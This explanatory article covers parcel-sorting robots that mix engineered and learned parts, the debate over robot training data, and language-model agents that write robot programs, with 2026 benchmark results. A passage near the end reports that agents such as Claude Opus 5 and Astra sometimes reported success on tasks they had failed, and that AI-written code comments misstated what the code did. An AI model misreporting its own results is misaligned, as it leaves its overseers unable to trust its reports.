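Z is the distance to the point, B the distance between the cameras, f the focal length in pixels and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and the cameras 10 centimetres apart, a point one metre away shifts by 100 pixels. If the software matches the wrong pixel and measures a shift of 99 pixels, it calculates a distance of 1.01 metres, and the arm pushes its suction cup a centimetre into the parcel.

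The formula is geometry, and engineers can write it down. Finding the matching pixels is harder because a plain white bag looks much the same all over, so Ambi uses a neural network for that. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg describe in *PRIME-1* how the company first trained the network on 10 million pairs of pictures from working sorters, by having it reconstruct one camera's view from the other's, and then trained it further to measure depth and choose where to grip.

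For the second job, the network estimates how likely the suction cups are to hold at each place on a parcel. To hard-code this, a person would have to write rules for every kind of packaging, every crease and every way one parcel can lie on another. The new network's estimates were 16% closer to the real success rates than those of the model it replaced, and its depth measurements had 19% less error. Both figures come from recorded pictures, so they don't measure how many fewer parcels the robots drop.

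Once the software has a grip position, it has to find a path for the arm. The arm's dimensions are known and the bin doesn't move, so the same inverse kinematics as in the factory cell gives the joint angles, and a motion planner searches for a path that avoids the walls of the bin. If the best-rated grip would make the arm hit a wall, the software can reject it and try the next. Ambi Robotics' product page, *Ambisort B-Series*, says that "AI" produces the motion plans as well as the grips. But Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the company, lists inverse kinematics and motion planning among the engineering methods that Ambi combines with learning (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, 2025).

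Suction cups have no sense of touch, but the airflow shows whether they are holding something, as Goldberg explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The arm puts the parcel on a conveyor, which carries it through a tunnel that scans all six sides. The barcode determines where the parcel goes, according to Ambi Robotics' *AI-powered modular parcel induction and sorting solution*. Vision Systems Design's *Next‑Gen Vision and OCR for Supply Chain Operations* reports that the company offers software that reads the printed text when a barcode is damaged or missing.

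| Part | Written or learned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match points in the two pictures | Learned | Packaging looks different each time |
| Calculate the distance | Written | Geometry gives the formula |
| Choose the grip | Learned | Too many shapes and materials for rules |
| Move the arm | Mostly written | The arm and the bin are known |
| Check the airflow | Written | One threshold is enough |
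| Read an intact barcode | Written | The code follows a published standard |
| Read a damaged label | Learned | Damage and print vary |
| Choose the destination | Written | The sorting centre has a list |

(For the airflow, the barcode and the destination, the table assumes the usual design.)

A few times an hour, a robot drops a parcel and a person helps out. At 500 parcels an hour, three drops would be a failure rate of 0.6%. Robotics & Automation News' *Ambi Robotics and OSM partner to automate parcel sortation systems* reports that one operator can oversee three or four of the machines, so with four machines someone would have to deal with a drop every five minutes. Plus One Robotics, another maker of parcel robots, uses a remote supervisor called a "Crew Chief" (Vision Systems Design, *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing*). A remote supervisor can choose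 a better grip on a screen, but someone on site still has to pick up parcels that fall on the floor.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg argued for this kind of mixture in his August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time covered about one year. At that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

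The editorial takes the estimate from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct for text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Large language models do train on trillions of words. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said the calculation covers only text.

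The number of years depends mostly on how fast people collect data. If they collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post, makes an even more optimistic calculation:

1. A robot records ten useful pieces of data a second and needs 2 trillion, which takes about 6,300 years of continuous work.
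2. Since no robot does useful things all the time, the post multiplies this by ten and rounds it up to 70,000 years.
3. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years.
4. Simulation and videos of people each cut the time by a factor of ten, which leaves 0.7 years.

Goldberg disagrees with the post about the last step. He considers simulation good for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but notoriously unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. If he is right about both simulation and video, 1,000 robots would still need 70 years. The post also acknowledges that the data must come from many different tasks and places, which is hard to arrange, and that a thousand robots folding the same towel would not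 provide it.

The data gap concerns robots that can do almost anything, so a company that only wants to sort parcels doesn't have to close it. Neither calculation shows that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and the arm that inserts a memory card learned the task in an hour and a half.

Goldberg proposes to close the data gap gradually with commercial robots. Engineering makes a robot reliable enough to sell, the working robot collects data, and the data improve the robot and help it learn related skills. He reports that Ambi's robots sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years of robot data. Satish and colleagues give a consistent total of more than 200,000 hours. But 22 years is about 1/4,500 of the 100,000 years in the gap, and all the data show parcels. The data may help a robot to stack boxes, as Ambi's newer machines do, but it's hard to see how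 a robot could learn to fold a shirt from them. Goldberg also has a financial interest in the conclusion, since his company sells the kind of robot he recommends.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). It describes a pattern from 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress later levels off. Then a more general method that can use much more computing power overtakes the system.

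Chess programs that relied on massive search outperformed those built on human understanding of the game, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Some 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton attributes all of this to the falling price of computation.

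Goldberg accepts that learning will eventually overtake engineering in robotics too, and disagrees only about the next few years. His case is stronger than it would have been for Go. A Go program learns by playing against itself, so a faster computer gives it more games to learn from, but a faster computer doesn't make a real parcel fall any sooner. An accurate simulator would remove this difference, which is why the dispute over simulation matters so much. Ambi's history weakens Goldberg's side of that dispute a little, because Satish and colleagues report that training in simulation let the company bring its first robots to market quickly. Simulation may have worked there because errors matter less when a suction cup lifts a box than when fingers grip a glass.

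Sutton's lesson is also compatible with some hand-built parts. He names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and a motion planner is a form of search. Engineers supply its model of the arm and the bin, and a faster computer can test more paths. The lesson counts more directly against a rule such as "grip boxes in the middle", which doesn't improve with more computation.

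Six roboticists debated the question "Data will solve robotics and automation: true or false?" at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents their arguments and was published alongside Goldberg's editorial. According to *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account from MIT CSAIL, where three of the six work, Daniela Rus argued that physical models fail outside controlled surroundings. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

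On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", and Aude Billard argued that real robot data are scarce and the variety of tasks is endless. Frank Park thought that people should use the physics of motion and force to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining data with physical models, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could predict. Tedrake, who had argued for data, also expected robotics would probably need both.

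A parcel sorter can use both learned and hard-coded parts. Nobody has a formula for how a half-empty plastic bag behaves under a suction cup, so it makes sense for the robot to learn how to grip one from examples. Engineers can hard-code the calculation of the arm's elbow angle because it doesn't require a large set of examples.

### Adding a learned correction to a designed command

In Ambi's sorter, written and learned parts take turns. Engineers can also combine them within a single command:

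u = u_designed + u_learned

Here a formula supplies most of the command, and a network adds a correction for the formula's errors. When the correction is trained with RL, the method is called residual reinforcement learning. The Siemens engineers used this method when they kept a PID controller for position and added a learned correction for contact.

TossingBot, a robot arm from 2019, used it to throw objects into boxes. Physics gives a release speed for each target, and a network adds a correction that depends on how the object looks and where the arm grips it. For a throw at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from, the speed is

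v = √(gD)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and D is the distance. A box one metre away needs 3.13 metres a second. Now suppose the arm holds a screwdriver by the handle, and it leaves the gripper 5% slower than intended. It lands 10 centimetres short and misses a box 15 centimetres wide. A correction of 0.16 metres a second puts it in the middle.

The formula handles how far things fly, so the network only has to learn how this screwdriver differs from the formula's ideal object. If someone moves the box to a new distance, the formula adjusts at once, and the old correction is probably still roughly right. A parcel sorter could use the same method to lower its suction cup. The hand-coded command would stop the cup at the measured surface, and the learned correction would push it a few millimetres further into a soft bag.

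An engineer can still read the hand-built formula, but that helps only if the network's correction stays small. If she limits the correction to 0.3 metres a second in either direction, an ideal object aimed at one metre will land between 0.82 and 1.2 metres away, whatever the network does. Without a limit, the network could cancel the formula, and she would learn nothing from reading it.

### Hand-written limits on a learned policy

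Engineers can also let a network produce the whole command and write only its limits. The simplest kind cuts off any speed or force above a maximum. Keeping an arm inside its workspace takes slightly more thought, because the arm needs room to stop. If it can brake at a rate a and is a distance x from the edge, its speed towards the edge must stay below

v_max = √(2ax)

If the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it may move at up to 2 metres a second when it is 40 centimetres from the edge, but only 1 metre a second at 10 centimetres. A limit that only stopped the motors at the edge would act too late.

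A reader can tell from these limits what the robot will not do, provided that its position sensors and brakes work, but not which parcel it will choose or how it will move towards that parcel. A robot can obey every limit and still be useless, for instance by pressing against the edge of its workspace because the network keeps outputting a position outside it. Training the network with the limits switched on makes this less likely. The limits also cover only measurable quantities, so it is easy to cap the speed of a suction cup but harder to write a rule against crushing a cake.

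A limit that protects people has to meet the stricter requirements that apply to safety functions on other industrial arms. Material Handling 24/7 reports that Ambi designed the third version of its A-Series sorter to ANSI R15.06, the American safety standard for industrial robots.

### Tracing a dropped parcel

Goldberg argues for separate parts mainly because engineers can test, repair and replace each one on its own. If a parcel ends up on the floor or in the wrong sack, an engineer can narrow down the cause, provided the sorter has logged its pictures, measurements and airflow.

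| What the log shows | Part at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The cup never sealed, and the measured distance was a centimetre out | Depth | Recalibrate the cameras, or retrain the network |
| The distance was right, but the cup landed on a crease | Choice of grip | Add the picture to the training data as a failure |
| The cup sealed, then lost the parcel in a fast turn | Arm motion | Lower the acceleration |
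| The scanner read the label correctly, but the parcel went to the wrong sack | Destination list | Correct the entry |

The last two repairs are edits that take minutes. Fixing a bad choice of grip means retraining a network, but even then she doesn't have to retest the destination list.

Sometimes the machine drops a parcel even though no single part is at fault. Suppose the cup tolerates an error of 6 millimetres, and the specification allows the depth measurement and the arm 5 millimetres each. If both are off by 4 millimetres in the same direction, the cup misses by 8 and drops the parcel, although each part would pass its own test. Testing the parts separately therefore can't replace testing the whole machine.

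A robot controlled by one large network still needs to be checked for faulty parts. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1*, about a model that controls robots directly, warns that a wrong coordinate frame or a minor hardware fault can make the robot's actions fail completely, however accurate the model is. By comparison, the developers saw a more accurate model as worth a few percentage points.

Each drop also improves the next version of the learned parts. The airflow sensor registers the failure, so nobody has to label it, and at three drops an hour, 200,000 hours of work would yield 600,000 examples of bad grips. The person who puts the parcel back keeps the machine running while it collects these examples, which is much less work than steering a household robot through a correction. But if the network wrongly rates a good grip as poor, the robot never tries it and so never collects the example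 that would correct the rating. Engineers therefore have to let the robot try some lower-rated grips on purpose and accept a few more drops.

### What gets lost between the parts

A boundary between two parts makes faults easier to find, but it can also remove information the next part needs. Suppose one part turns the pictures into a map of distances and the next chooses a grip from that map alone. A flat cardboard box and a flat plastic bag can have the same shape, but suction might hold the cardboard 98% of the time and the plastic only 80%. With one of each in the bin, the robot can't tell them apart from the map, so it chooses at random and fails in 11% of its picks on average. With the original pictures, it could choose the cardboard and fail in 2%.

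An engineer can fix this by also passing on the colour picture, but only once she realises it is needed. A network trained on the whole task can learn which details matter. In the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a writer who used to favour separate parts expects robots to keep having them, but with the boundaries set by the available data instead of a designer, and with all the parts trained together.

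How a person divides a task can still save a lot of training. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa (2020), in *On Simple Reactive Neural Networks for Behaviour-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a simulated pick-and-place task into approaching a block, grasping it and carrying it to a target. They trained a small network for each stage while hand-written code did the other two, and then used RL to learn the order of the stages. The robot needed about 8,000 attempts, compared with 95,000 for a network trained on the whole task. But three of the four ways they tried of training the separate networks took about as long as the single network. The fast one trained each stage separately and reused, unchanged, the layers that process the robot's sensor readings.

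Ambi Robotics has also moved towards sharing one model between tasks. In early 2025, Satish and colleagues reported results for depth and grip from one pre-trained network. In February 2026, Ambi began licensing its software for other companies' robots. The software's skills, which include inspecting parcels and placing them precisely, all run on the same model. If each skill has its own fine-tuned copy of that model, like Physical Intelligence's specialist policies, only a change to the shared pre-training would affect them all.

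### Sorters at work in 2026

The company now claims over 250,000 hours of work and 150 million parcels. It expects to pass 500,000 hours by the end of 2026, but its total grew by about 50,000 hours in the 13 months before the announcement, so the fleet would have to work about six times as many hours per month. The company also claims "over 99.9% uptime", which measures the share of time the machines are available, not how many parcels they drop.

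In August, X Square Robot (2026), a Shenzhen company that relies more on learning, livestreamed an arm that picked parcels from a pile, turned their labels towards the scanner and fed them onto a conveyor. A learned model chose how to handle each parcel without rules for every type. The company reported 1,816 parcels an hour with over 98% accuracy. That is more than three times Ambi's speed, though 98% accuracy would mean 36 errors an hour. Ambi's few drops an hour suggest a lower error rate, but the two companies may count different things as errors, and a livestream is a much easier test than four years of sorting customers' parcels.

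Generalist, which trains models for many kinds of manual work, claimed in April that its GEN-1 had reached "production-level success rates". Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts the figure at 99%. In a sorting centre, that would mean five failures an hour at Ambi's speed, close to the rate Goldberg describes. But GEN-1's tasks were different, and the claims on both sides come from companies with products to sell. To find out which design drops fewer parcels, a sorting centre would have to run both on the same mix of parcels for several weeks and count how often a person had to step in.

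## Robot programs written by language models

In Ambi's sorter, engineers wrote some parts by hand and had an algorithm learn the others. A language model can now write much of the code that engineers would otherwise write by hand. It receives an instruction such as "lift the red cube" and a list of functions for seeing and moving, then writes a program for the robot to run. Liang and colleagues introduced this method, called code as policy, in *Code as Policies* (2022).

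In an earlier system, the language model wrote a Python program before the robot moved. The program could use the camera, but its rules, including those for handling failure, stayed fixed during the run. If the program had no instructions for a dropped cube, the robot carried on without the cube. Newer systems use an *agent*, a language model connected to software that runs its programs and returns the printed output, error messages and sometimes pictures. The model can then write a corrected program while the robot is still working.

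Early programs also relied on functions that engineers had tuned for particular jobs. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `stack_objs_in_order()`. With such a function, the model only has to write one line, so a successful run mainly shows that the engineer's function works.

### Lifting a red cube

Here is a simplified version of code that an agent wrote for this task in one of Fu and colleagues' simulations.

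```
1   picture, depth = look()
2   cube  = segment(picture, "red cube")
3   grasp = plan_grasp(depth, cube)
4   open_gripper()
5   move_to(grasp, 10 cm above)
6   move_to(grasp)
7   close_gripper()
8   move_to(grasp, 25 cm above)
9   picture, depth = look()
10  cube = segment(picture, "red cube")
11  if mean_height(cube, depth) < 15 cm: try again from line 1
```

In line 2, a neural network marks the pixels that belong to the cube. In line 3, another network proposes grips and scores them. The rest is geometry. A depth camera measures the distance Z to each pixel, and the sideways position follows from

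X = (u − c)Z / f

where u is the pixel's column, c the column at the centre of the picture and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 600, a point 0.8 metres away and 120 columns right of centre lies 16 centimetres to the right. The same formula gives the vertical position from the pixel's row. A matrix that holds the camera's position and direction then converts the result into the robot's coordinates, and inverse kinematics turns each target into joint angles, as in the factory cell.

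Line 11 checks the result. The cube is about 5 centimetres high and the table is at height zero, so a cube above 15 centimetres must be in the gripper. Nobody had programmed this check or the second try in advance. A reader can also see that if the cube started on a shelf 20 centimetres high, the check would wrongly pass before the robot had touched the cube.

### Twelve models and seven experts

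Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on seven simulated tasks: lifting, stacking and restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and lifting or handing over an object with two arms. Each model had 100 trials per task in each setting. For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs using the same functions. They debugged these programs until they succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The programs for lifting or stacking a cube took less than a day. Those for peg insertion and the two-armed handover took two to three weeks each, partly because the underlying software kept changing.

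Fu and colleagues found that no model matched the experts in one attempt with low-level functions, such as one that computes joint angles. Models did better when the instructions included examples of how to use the functions, better still with ready-made functions for whole steps, and best when the simulator also supplied the objects' true positions. They conclude that much of the earlier success of code as policy came from the people who designed the functions. But ready-made functions restrict what a program can do. With low-level functions, one model wrote a program that looked for a brown spill with one vision network, searching for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid" if that failed.

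Allowing the models only one attempt is a harsh test, since the experts had days to debug. Most models improved when they could read the output of their programs and try again. Adding the camera picture made the results worse than text alone, perhaps because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. Having a second model describe in words what had changed since the last attempt worked better.

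An agent called CaP-Agent0 combined these findings. It received the written descriptions and a library of nine helper functions that a model had extracted from earlier successful programs. At each step it generated nine candidate programs and merged them into one. Using only low-level functions and the library, it matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks.

This doesn't mean that the agent programs as well as the experts, because the experts' programs had to work without changes, while the agent could look at the result and write new code during the trial. Fu and colleagues intended this difference, because it is what separates a finished script from an agent in practice. The library is a more serious problem for the comparison, because its functions came from programs for the same seven tasks.

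### Changed positions and changed instructions

Fu and colleagues also compared the agent with VLAs, which learn from demonstrations, on LIBERO-PRO. This simulated benchmark alters familiar tasks by either swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. The strongest VLA in the comparison was π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Each figure is the average over ten tasks, with 50 trials per task.

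| Group of tasks | What changed | π0.5 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | Positions | 17% | 22% |
| | Instruction | 1% | 18% |
| Different goals | Positions | 38% | 26% |
| | Instruction | 0% | 17% |
| Different places | Positions | 20% | 12% |
| | Instruction | 1% | 14% |

The agent handled new instructions better because its program refers to the object by name, so changing the name changes the target. When positions were swapped, π0.5 tended to succeed almost always or never on a given task. It put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 98% of trials and never turned on the stove, while the agent succeeded in 62% and 66% of trials, respectively.

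Both did poorly overall, and a robot that fails four times out of five is not useful in a kitchen. Many of the agent's failures came from the functions it called. When a program used the vision network to find the alphabet soup, the network often marked the tomato sauce instead. The robot also gripped objects at a slant and knocked over others nearby, because its motion-planning software did not check for collisions.

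### From the simulator to a real arm

CaP-Agent0 also controlled real robots. It found a lime under one of three cups and picked the wooden blocks that completed a sum, but these were demonstrations without success rates. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it when its programs succeeded. They then tested its programs on a real Franka arm, with 25 trials per task.

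| Author of the program | Lift a cube | Stack two cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen before RL | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after RL | 84% | 76% |

Before training, the model's program for stacking a red cube on a green one moved the gripper over the green cube and opened the gripper without first picking up the red cube. After training, the program picked up the red cube first and calculated the release height from the sizes of both cubes. Both corrections apply on a real table as well as in a simulator. The four-legged robot that lost 95% of its speed outside the simulator had instead learned motor commands, which depend much more on the exact physics.

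### The models of September 2026

Three studies from September 2026 tested newer models. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The agents had colour images and functions for geometry and motion, but no depth camera and no separate networks to find objects or propose grips. Each of nine combinations of model and surrounding software made 75 attempts, and their success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%.

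GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, did best. It solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in three attempts, and a typical attempt took eight minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved nine. Part of that gap may come from the software around the models, because another model, Claude Opus 5, went from 19 tasks solved to 14 when its software was changed. Each task had only one fixed starting scene, so the scores don't measure how well the agents cope with new scenes.

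In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Astra on real robot arms. The agent took pictures, wrote and ran short programs, looked at the results and continued until it judged the task complete. In a faster version, it sent several measurement and movement commands at once, and the software stopped the sequence if something unexpected happened. Here are six of the eight tasks, with average times and costs for successful runs.

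| Task | Success | Time and cost | Success, faster version | Time and cost, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min, $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 8 min, $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min, $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10 min, $4.19 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min, $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17 min, $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min, $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 4 min, $1.69 |
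| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 min, $24.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Fold a towel, both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min, $7.46 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the time was spent on computation. In one 49-minute assembly, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time, and the robot was moving for less than a quarter of it. Cheaper models can do some of these tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model running on a local computer, packed four objects into a box in all five trials. It took just under ten minutes, while Astra took seven.

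Jia and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs to stay involved during the run. In the ASPIRE method, an agent writes a program, improves it in simulation and on the real robot, and then freezes it. On the pyramid, ASPIRE's program succeeded in all 25 simulated trials but only one of ten real ones. The agent that kept observing and rewriting during the run succeeded in all ten real trials. On the four-pair assembly, the frozen program never succeeded on the real robot.

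*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that models succeeded more often when they chose each step after seeing the result of the last, this time in simulation. One agent wrote tools, each for a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it. Once the tools had been validated, the researchers allowed no further changes to them. A second agent then chose a tool, looked at the result and chose the next. Two models succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts this way, and in 12 of 50 when they had to write the whole sequence in advance with the same tools. In 18 of the 50 pairs of attempts, only one method succeeded, and in 17 of those it was the step-by-step method. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 times.

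The next table compares Claude Opus 5.5 with Simate-beta, which had the highest average of the learned policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Task | Learned policy | Opus, deciding after each tool | Opus, program written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| Pour balls into a vase | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Fold clothes | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Swap blocks | 39% | 80% | 20% |
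| Stack blocks | 69% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 58% | 60% | 24% |

The learned policy was better at pouring liquid and folding clothes, and the agent was better at the other three tasks. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard uses different test rules and Opus had five attempts per task, so a single success is worth 20 percentage points. The agent's tools for swapping blocks also included a procedure made for that task. The evidence for agents is stronger when scenes are rearranged. Ge and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which learned policies typically kept 12 to 16% of their success when the layout changed at random, while Astra, using a different set of tools, kept 87%.

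Ge and colleagues' system folded clothes with real robot arms in eight of ten trials, taking about four minutes each. Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of over 90% for folding T-shirts and shorts within 200 seconds, but the two tests used different garments and rules for success.

### Cheap scripts and difficult contact

Household robots seemed to need learning partly because nobody could write a script for every garment and every kitchen, but language-model agents have weakened that reason. An agent can write a program for a new task in minutes, without demonstrations, and adapt it when something goes wrong, such as a tube falling over. A robot that needs many behaviours is therefore a less clear case for learning than it was, at least when those behaviours consist of picking things up and putting them somewhere.

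A program that is cheap to run can still be unreliable. ASPIRE's program for assembling two pairs of parts took about an hour and $18.90 to prepare, and had no model fees after that. The agent that stayed involved cost $4.47 per assembly and took three times as long. If the program always worked, it would be cheaper from the fifth assembly on, but it worked in only two of five real trials. A factory that repeats one job for years can afford an engineer to test and correct such a program until it is reliable. A household that wants one towel folded can't afford that, and may not want to pay $24 to have it folded either.

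Using a language model to write the program also doesn't supply the missing physics of contact, because the model has no better formula for cloth or splashing water than an engineer does. Fu and colleagues consider programs brittle for inserting and pouring, where the robot has to react continuously to what it sees. In Ge and colleagues' tests, one tool call with Astra took 44 seconds on average. A VLA that sends 50 commands a second would send 2,200 in that time, and could base each one on a new picture. During the call, the tool can respond to a slipping cup only if its author thought to include a rule for it.

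Tasks that involve slow contact are easier. In Jia and colleagues' assembly task, the agent lowered a pin a little, checked a new picture and lowered it further. This works because a half-inserted pin stays in place during the check, whereas water keeps flowing during a pour. Fu and colleagues suggest that a program should handle the order of the steps and recovery from mistakes, and call a VLA for the motions that need constant feedback.

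### Readable programs, unreadable authors

Code as policy seems to restore the main advantage of a script, which is that a person can read it. In the red-cube example, a reader can find the fault with the shelf without running the program. But much of what the robot does depends on the two networks in lines 2 and 3, so every line of the program may be correct when the robot picks up tomato sauce instead of soup. The factory arm's script had the same problem once it relied on a camera.

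Comments in the code can also mislead. One of the programs that Fu and colleagues published chooses between proposed grips and prefers those that point steeply downwards. A comment gives the minimum downward tilt as 60 degrees, but the code accepts anything over 30 degrees below the horizontal. The program also prints that it is evaluating the top 10 candidates, then goes through up to 20. These mistakes may be harmless, and human programmers make them too, but a reviewer who relied on the comments would misunderstand what the robot will do.

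A more basic difficulty is that the program may not be the policy. Jia and colleagues describe their agent with the formula

u_k ~ π_θ(· | g, I, H_k, W_k)

Here u_k is the agent's next step, such as taking a picture or running a program. It depends on the task g, the robot's interface I, the history H_k of everything so far, and the agent's saved files W_k. The symbol ~ means the model draws the step from a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to different steps. The policy π_θ is the language model itself, with parameters θ that nobody can read.

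Someone who reads all the programs after a run can find out what the robot did and often why it failed, which is much more than they could learn from a VLA's logs. They can't use those programs to predict what the robot will do in the next run, because the agent began each of Jia and colleagues' main trials with an empty workspace and wrote its programs afresh. Freezing the program would make it as predictable as other scripts, but in the September studies frozen programs failed far more often. Ge and colleagues' frozen tools are a compromise, because an engineer can read and test each tool beforehand but can't tell which one the agent will choose next.

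### Corrections in plain language

People can correct these robots without programming or steering them. One of Fu and colleagues' robots missed an apple because it gripped too high. Someone typed "grasped the apple too high", the agent changed the code, and the second attempt succeeded. The person only had to describe the fault, whereas the factory engineer had to measure the new blanks.

How long such a correction lasts depends on where the system stores it. If the correction changes only the current program, the robot may make the same mistake in its next session. Jia and colleagues let the agent save notes, settings and programs for later runs. Over five versions of these notes, the average time to build a pyramid fell by 18%. A note is easy to read and delete, unlike a change to a network's weights, but the model may still apply it wrongly.

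Ge and colleagues corrected the robot's behaviour by revising its tools. One of them used plain-language instructions to guide the programming agent through seven revisions of the pick-and-place tool, each with tests, so that it could fold clothes. The original tool treated a shirt as a large rigid object and rejected it. Later versions pinched the cloth, moved both arms together and released the cloth above the layers already folded. Four agents using the final tool succeeded in 5 of 40 simulated attempts, while a person who chose the pinch points on a screen succeeded in 4 of 5. The tool therefore worked, and the agents failed mainly because they chose the wrong pinch points. In a VLA, it would be much harder to tell whether a failure came from the choice of pinch points or from the movements that followed.

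The person also needs to know when a correction is necessary, and the agent's own report can be wrong. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, three of Astra's 57 reports of success were wrong (5%), compared with 13 of 49 (27%) for Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's standard software. Someone who checks only the failures that the robot reports would miss these errors.

Few people will review the code before each run. The published code for checking and re-gripping the red cube is about 100 lines long, which would take about 17 minutes to read at ten seconds a line. Fu and colleagues' agents averaged less than two minutes per attempt at stacking cubes, including writing the program. Their interface shows the code and the progress of each step, and people can type comments between attempts, after the arm has already moved.

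Reviewing the parts that stay the same is more practical. In Jia and colleagues' system, a separate controller keeps every motion within limits on speed and workspace, whatever the agent writes. Ge and colleagues' software checks each complete path before the arm starts. An engineer can approve these limits once, as she would for a learned policy, and test each tool before anyone uses it. But putting the wrong can in the basket breaks none of these limits, so someone still has to check the result.

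The law may require more than this. These agents write new control logic during every run, even though their parameters stay fixed, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines don't apply. Those rules can require explanations for operators. Comments in the program are easy to provide but can be wrong, and the one about 60 degrees would have misled operators.
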